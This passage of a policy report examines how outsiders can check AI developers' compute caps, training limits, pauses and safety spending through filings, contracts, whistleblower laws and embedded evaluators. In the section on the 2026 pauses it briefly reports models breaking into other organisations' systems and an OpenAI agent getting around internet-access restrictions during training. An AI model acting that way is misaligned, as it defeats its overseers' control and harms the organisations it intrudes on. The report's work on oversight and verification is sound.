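If the government bought the chips and trained the models itself, the developer's accounts might show only a fee for its staff. Nvidia's revenue would still include the chip sales, but a monitor wouldn't know who owned the chips. The developer might also stop publishing system cards. The EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

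### Recognising what is missing

The table shows how each kind of omission looks to a reader and where the missing fact might turn up.

| Omission | What the reader sees | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| Immaterial fact | Nothing | Filings by smaller companies involved |
| Merged results | A broad heading such as "Alphabet-level activities" | Recalculated figures after a change of segments |
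| Unnamed customer | "Customer A" and a share of revenue | Press releases from the same quarter |
| Redacted contract term | Brackets, and a notice on the first page | The other party's copy |
| Unfinished prospectus | An empty space where a number should be | The next amendment |
| Redaction under SB 53 | A gap with a reason | An earlier version of the document |
| Shell company | An unfamiliar company and a code name | Permits, land records and NDAs in other towns |
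| Classified work | A total with no description, or an agency's statement | Government budgets and contract notices |

Blanks are easy to confuse with redactions. IBTimes UK, for example, called the total of Anthropic's commitments "redacted" when it had been left blank. Companies routinely leave the share price and the number of shares blank until just before a listing. National Law Review notes that Anthropic also left blank the number of shares insiders could sell on each of about 23 possible dates, as the software company Figma had done in 2025.

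A company's address can also be misleading. Mint found that Anthropic's official head office is a mail drop in San Francisco that many start-ups use, so two companies with the same address may be otherwise unrelated.

### When secrecy is justified

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information private. A supplier that knew what Anthropic pays Amazon per chip could use the figure in its own negotiations. Delivery dates could help a competitor guess when Anthropic will train its next model.

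Local NDAs have a similar defence. Susan Bourgeois, who runs Louisiana's economic development agency, told WWNO that companies wouldn't share their plans without them. Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, said that a new campus can affect a listed company's share price, and that an NDA protects local officials from accidentally breaking insider-trading rules.

Both arguments are strongest before the deal is done. Once the company announces a signed contract, trading on the news is no longer insider trading, and competing towns can't win the project. Officials in West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, went further and chose not to sign NDAs for a $10 billion data centre. They put the agreements on water and power, the land appraisals and the final contract on the parish's website. Their example shows that a large project can go ahead without this secrecy, though other companies might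 not accept the same terms.

Security is a stronger argument for secrecy because some harms can't be undone. A foreign government that steals a model's weights can keep using them. Monitors don't need companies to publish their network plans, access controls or the names of staff who can reach the weights, which would help a thief, or the layout of cooling and power equipment, which could help a saboteur.

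A developer's total computing capacity is much less sensitive. OpenAI and SpaceX have both published theirs, so neither can have thought the figure very dangerous to disclose. Keeping the location of a giant campus secret also protects it very little, because satellites can photograph it. Secrecy works better for sites under 100 megawatts, which Epoch AI is also most likely to miss.

One compromise is to publish only combined totals. The EU already collects the installed IT power of data centres with 500 kilowatts or more and publishes the data in aggregate. This would work less well for frontier developers because there are few. If OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies in a total, each could subtract its own figure to find the other's.

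Delayed publication would solve that problem but make the figures less useful. A year-old capacity figure would reveal little about a competitor's next model and would be good enough for studying long-term growth, but it would arrive too late to help with a six-month pause in training. A regulator overseeing the pause would need the current figure in confidence, and the public would have to trust the regulator's conclusion.

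### Employees who report what filings omit

An employee may know about a cluster or an abandoned safety test that no public document mentions. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, people can't be held liable for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if they do it solely to report a suspected violation of the law.

If a whistleblower's tip leads to a case with penalties of more than $1 million, the SEC can award the person 10% to 30% of the money it collects. Its Rule 21F-17 bans companies from obstructing people who want to report possible securities violations, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

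The rule also applies to private companies. In September 2023 the energy company Monolith Resources paid $225,000 to settle charges that it had made departing employees give up whistleblower awards.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment and severance agreements. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive any whistleblower award. They also alleged that the agreements barred staff from criticising the company, with no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

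Even if OpenAI's agreements had been flawless, the SEC's rules would have left a large gap, because they protect reports of securities violations. An employee who objects to a dangerous but lawful experiment gets little help from those rules unless the company has misled investors about it.

California closed part of the gap in January 2026, when SB 53 took effect. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A data-centre technician who noticed an undeclared cluster might not qualify for this protection, although California's general whistleblower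 law protects workers who report suspected lawbreaking.

The EU's whistleblower protection covers more people, including contractors and former employees, and has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers nationwide who report dangers as well as violations.

Most of these laws protect people who talk to the authorities rather than to journalists. The authorities usually keep the reports confidential, so the public may learn nothing until a regulator brings a case. Employees on classified projects have fewer options. They can go to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but giving classified information to the press can be a crime.

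## Testing specific commitments: capacity caps, training limits, pauses and safety spending

Outsiders usually have to test a developer's promises against the public record, because few whistleblowers come forward. How well this works depends on the promise, which might be to keep total computing capacity under a cap, keep each training run under a limit, pause training for a while, or give a fixed share of computing to safety research.

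### A cap on total capacity

A capacity cap has to cover the chips a developer uses, whoever owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so a cap on owned chips would hardly restrict either company.

The wording must also specify whether to count the chips that a cloud provider uses to sell the developer's models to its own customers. Epoch AI thinks this choice could change the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10% to 25%. OpenAI has had a better case for leaving these chips out since April 2026, when it stopped receiving a share of Microsoft's revenue from them.

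If each developer agreed to use no more than 1 million H100e, an outsider could be 95% confident of a breach once the whole 90% interval for a developer's use was above 1 million, because there is a 5% chance that the true figure is below the interval's lower end. The table shows how large the middle estimate would have to be for this to happen, assuming the intervals stay proportionally as wide as they were for the end of 2025. These figures are calculated from Epoch AI's intervals and are not Epoch AI's own findings.

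| Developer | Middle estimate at which a breach is clear | Excess over the cap |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | 1.08 million H100e | 80,000 |
| OpenAI | 1.39 million H100e | 390,000 |
| Anthropic | 1.41 million H100e | 410,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.56 million H100e | 560,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.64 million H100e | 640,000 |

OpenAI's excess of 390,000 H100e is nearly as large as the whole Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic. At the $49,000 per H100e that Meta spent in 2025, the excess would cost about $19 billion.

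It is also hard to confirm that a company has complied. For an outsider to be 95% confident that OpenAI had kept to the cap, the top of the interval for OpenAI would have to be below 1 million, which requires a middle estimate of about 790,000 or lower. If the middle estimate were between 790,000 and 1.39 million, the outsider couldn't tell whether OpenAI had kept to the cap.

A breach would probably grow quickly. OpenAI's capacity grew between 3.2-fold and 4.5-fold in 2025, and a company growing that fast would exceed the cap by 39% about three months after reaching it. Epoch AI published its estimates for December 2025 nine months later, in September 2026. With a similar delay, outsiders would learn of the breach about a year after it began, and by then the company's capacity could be more than three times the cap.

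Contracts can give an earlier warning. Anthropic has $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027. At the $1.70 per H100e-hour that Epoch AI's figures imply for OpenAI, this would pay for an average of about 4.7 million H100e:

$70.7 billion ÷ ($1.70 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 4.7 million H100e

The price could easily be wrong by a third, and some of the money pays for other things. Even so, if Anthropic accepted a cap of 2 million H100e now, its prospectus would already show that it had ordered far more compute than it could use under the cap. A monitor would then ask which contracts it planned to cancel.

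Changes in spending commitments are also worth watching. Rijo notes that Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud rose from $114.5 billion to about $121.3 billion in the week between two versions of the prospectus. A company that had promised to freeze capacity would need to explain an increase like that, though the reason could be a higher price for the same chips.

### A limit on single training runs

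A limit on training runs is much harder to test, because a run can be large enough to worry a regulator and still be small next to a developer's total capacity. Take a limit of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. If OpenAI had put its estimated 1.74 million H100e on one run at the end of 2025, and the chips had worked at 40% of their rated 8-bit speed, it would have reached the limit in less than a day:

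1.74 million × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.38 × 10²¹ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (1.38 × 10²¹) ≈ 72,500 seconds, or about 20 hours

This calculation does not describe anything OpenAI did. It assumes that every chip could work on the same run, although the chips are spread over many sites and about half were serving customers. With only the half used for research, the run would take about 40 hours. If it also used 16-bit numbers, which H100s process at half the speed, it would take about 80 hours.

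The uncertainty in the capacity estimate is far larger than the capacity needed for one run. Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI goes from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100e. On the same assumptions, the difference of 940,000 H100e could perform about 2.35 × 10²⁸ operations in a year, enough for about 235 runs at the limit. An outsider who doesn't know whether those chips exist can't detect one forbidden run among them.

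Reported spending is too coarse to reveal a single training run either. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 35 million H100e-hours, which would cost about $60 million at $1.70 an hour. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs for the third quarter at $9.9 billion, while Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) rounds them to $10 billion. That rounding difference, about $100 million, is more than the cost of the run.

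The filing gives more exact figures, but a monitor would still need to know what the bill would have been without the run, and nobody outside Anthropic can predict a $9.9 billion bill to within 1%.

A higher limit would be easier to test. A run of 10²⁸ operations would cost about $6 billion and need 1.6 million H100e for three months. That is more than Anthropic's estimated capacity at the end of 2025, so outsiders could have been fairly confident that Anthropic couldn't finish such a run in three months. But the test stops working as capacity grows. If OpenAI now has 5 million H100e, it could finish the same run in about a month.

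A developer could also avoid a badly written limit by counting each stage of training, such as pre-training and reinforcement learning, as a separate run. SB 53 addresses this by adding the compute used in later stages to that of the original run. Outsiders can't check the total, because developers rarely publish how much compute they used for any stage.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

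OpenAI and Anthropic said they had paused some training in the summer of 2026, after their models broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

In September an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on internet access during training. By 25 September the company had announced a wider pause. The Press Trust of India reported that the pause covered training, evaluation and tool use by OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

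Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Its prospectus also describes a pre-training delay, which NDTV reported lasted more than a month.

OpenAI publishes no accounts, so Anthropic's are the better place to look for evidence of a pause. They cover July to September as a separate quarter and show no sign of a pause. Computing and infrastructure costs rose from about $5.6 billion in the second quarter to $9.9 billion in the third. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that total operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, so computing and infrastructure account for about 60% of the increase.

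In the filing, Anthropic attributes its third-quarter loss mainly to "$5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments". That was only about half of the quarter's computing bill, and the rest came from longer contracts. A reader who mistook the $5.0 billion for the whole bill would conclude that computing spending fell by about a tenth from the second quarter, and might credit the pause.

How large a drop should a monitor expect? In the first half of 2026, at least 66% of Anthropic's computing bill went on training, research and internal use. If that share held in the third quarter, stopping all of this work for a month would have freed about $2.2 billion of computing:

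$9.9 billion × 0.66 ÷ 3 ≈ $2.2 billion

Anthropic paused much less than that. If the pause affected 25% of the research chips for three weeks, which is a guess for illustration, it would have freed about $0.4 billion of computing in a quarter when the bill rose by $4.3 billion for other reasons. Even if Anthropic had cut its spending by the full $0.4 billion, an outsider would probably have missed the saving.

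### Why the bill stays the same

Anthropic probably saved little or nothing, because much of its computing comes under take-or-pay contracts, which require payment whether or not the capacity is used. It owes Google and Amazon minimum payments on these terms, and The Indian Express notes that about 80% of the commitments in the September draft of the prospectus were similarly hard to get out of.

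Anthropic also records the expense of computing capacity as the capacity becomes available to it, not as it uses the chips, according to Tom's Hardware. If it left every chip it had under a take-or-pay contract switched off for a month, it would record the same expense for those chips as if it had trained on them day and night.

Anthropic also usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, 2026). Half of the third-quarter bill came from longer contracts, and Anthropic probably committed to much of that spending in 2025. It bought the short-term half later, when customers wanted more computing than it had booked.

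Letting short-term computing contracts lapse would save Anthropic money during a pause only if it could end them in time, which depends on the notice it has to give. Its contract with SpaceX will allow either side to cancel on 90 days' notice, but only after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Even then, cancelling wouldn't save money during a two-week pause, because Anthropic would still be paying for the chips when it resumed training.

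Anthropic also has a good reason to keep chips that its researchers stop using, because it can use them to serve customers. The filing says that Anthropic has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", meaning that customers want more computing than it can supply. When a chip moves from research to serving customers, the cloud provider sends the same bill and the data centre may draw almost as much power as before, so satellite images and electricity records wouldn't reveal the change.

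A pause will probably become harder to see in Anthropic's computing bill. The Tribune reports that Anthropic expects to use more short-term computing in the near term, but Nolan writes that the company's own data-centre programme, Anthropic Direct, is meant to replace this with cheaper long-term capacity. As that happens, less of the bill will be able to change during a pause.

Take-or-pay contracts make a pause more expensive as well as harder to detect. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its payments to suppliers continue. If a rival released a better model during a pause, Anthropic could lose sales and still owe the same amount for chips. But Anthropic could afford a short pause. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according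 to The Tech Portal, so a month of idle research chips at $2.2 billion would use less than 2% of that.

### Other signs of a pause

The split between research costs and the cost of serving customers is a better measure. If Anthropic moves chips from training to serving customers, some of the expense should move from the first category to the second, even though the total stays the same. In the example above, the research share would fall from 66% to about 62%. However, that share rose from about 51% to 66% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, so a drop of four percentage points could have many other causes.

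A long pause should eventually show up as a gap in product releases. The draft prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as necessary to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 in September, and Observer reports that it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

These releases don't contradict the company's account of its pauses, because it paused only part of its work and could have done most of the training earlier. A gap in releases of six months or more would be better evidence that it had stopped training new models, but a monitor would have to wait that long to see it.

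OpenAI's pauses are even harder to check. If its contracts work like Anthropic's, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave would report much the same revenue from OpenAI whether or not it used their chips. The evidence for the pauses is therefore OpenAI's own statements, which makes them "claimed", one grade below Anthropic's "probable" delay in pre-training.

Securities filings can be more useful for showing when a conditional promise is about to apply. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, imposes additional requirements if AI greatly speeds up progress. In its amended filing of 2 November, the company warned that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Investors and monitors therefore know to ask about this when the next filing appears.

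They have little to check the answer against. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, but this doesn't show how much faster the company's research is going, because Claude might write a lot of code that saves researchers only a little time.

### A share of computing for safety

Anthropic said in a September blog post that 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development in a sample week in July went to safety. Of the computing used for the part of this work that AI systems drive themselves, 12% went to safety. A company could truthfully quote only the higher figure, so a commitment on safety spending has to specify the total against which the percentage is measured.

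Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or about $228 million a week, so the 6% comes to roughly $14 million. At the third quarter's rate of spending, and with the same research share, it would be about $30 million. Both figures could be too high, since internal use includes ordinary work that Anthropic may not count as research and development.

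A monitor can't turn this into an annual figure. One week is about 2% of a year, and Anthropic chose the week. The usual share could be much lower if a large safety experiment was running then, or higher if a big training run had temporarily taken most of the chips.

The definition of safety work matters at least as much. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests is safety work, but it also makes the model easier to sell to businesses. If Anthropic spent another 5% of its research computing on such mixed work, it could justify reporting either 6% or 11%, depending on whether it counted that work.

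The prospectus is less useful than the blog post. The Indian Express reports that the draft Reuters saw didn't disclose Anthropic's spending on safety research. The company did warn investors that safety research competes with model development for computing, money and skilled staff, and that its returns are unclear. At $30 million a week, the computing would come to about $390 million a quarter, or 2.3% of third-quarter revenue, so Anthropic may have judged the amount immaterial.

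A developer may also want to give different audiences different impressions of its safety spending. The public and potential recruits may like to hear that it spends heavily, while some investors would see the same spending as a drag on profits. thezvi thinks Anthropic plays down in the S-1 how much it is willing to sacrifice for safety. If so, a safety budget in a prospectus would be more believable than one in a blog post, since the company would have less reason to exaggerate it.

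In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team responsible never got close to that amount. Baker and colleagues cite that report as evidence that AI companies have sometimes fallen short of their commitments to invest in safety.

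The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because the base was fixed in 2023. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of that year. A fifth of this is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 1.9 gigawatts it had two years later. The 2023 base may have included capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not received, which would raise the share somewhat. No outsider could have used public documents to tell whether OpenAI was keeping the promise, and the public found out because people talked to a journalist.

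### What more access would settle

A duty to report computing capacity would help most in checking compliance with a cap. The United States came close to having one. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 50,000 H100e at their rated 8-bit speed. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule.

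If a similar duty existed, OpenAI would have to declare one number, and outsiders would no longer have to work with a range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The remaining problem would be chips it didn't declare. Nvidia's sales and the cloud providers' accounts would help outsiders look for them, because declared chips should add up to roughly the number sold.

Verifying a limit on training runs requires access to the computing work itself. Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office can already ask a developer how much computing it used to train a model, but it would still have to judge whether the answer was true. Baker and colleagues describe devices that could intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the work the developer had declared. Other devices would measure power use, so that inspectors could check whether the declared jobs accounted for all of it.

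Companies could fit some of these devices to existing chips, but many of the devices don't exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that determined cheats could get around them until more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner because they don't need new technology.

The most promising way to check a commitment to pause is an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company. Dario Amodei proposed this in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slower progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators whether or not other companies did, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same.

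An evaluator with access to the logs of the software that assigns chips to jobs could determine within days whether a company had paused training. They could check whether a training job had stopped, what replaced it and when it restarted. An evaluator who only tested finished models would know little more about the pause than the public does. It also matters whether evaluators can publish without the company's permission, because a confidential finding would leave everyone else relying on the company's word.

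The White House accord of 29 September 2026 provides for outside auditors, internal controls and a board committee. Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that dismissed its auditor might be embarrassed but would face no penalty under the accord.

An auditor who examines internal controls could find out whether a company has a procedure for stopping a training run and whether staff follow it. But the auditor would need the same logs as an embedded evaluator to confirm that no forbidden run took place.

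The board committee could be more independent at Anthropic than at most companies, because a trust whose members have no financial stake elects four of the company's seven directors, according to The Tech Portal. But thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits, which suit a promise about safety spending because the auditor could add up all 52 weeks instead of relying on a single week in July. The developer would have to set its definition of safety work at the start of the year and keep records of which jobs counted. But an annual audit is a poor way to enforce a pause. An audit of 2026 that began in January 2027 would come at least four months after OpenAI ended its two-week pause in August, and the auditor could tell the public only whether the company had kept a promise that had already expired.
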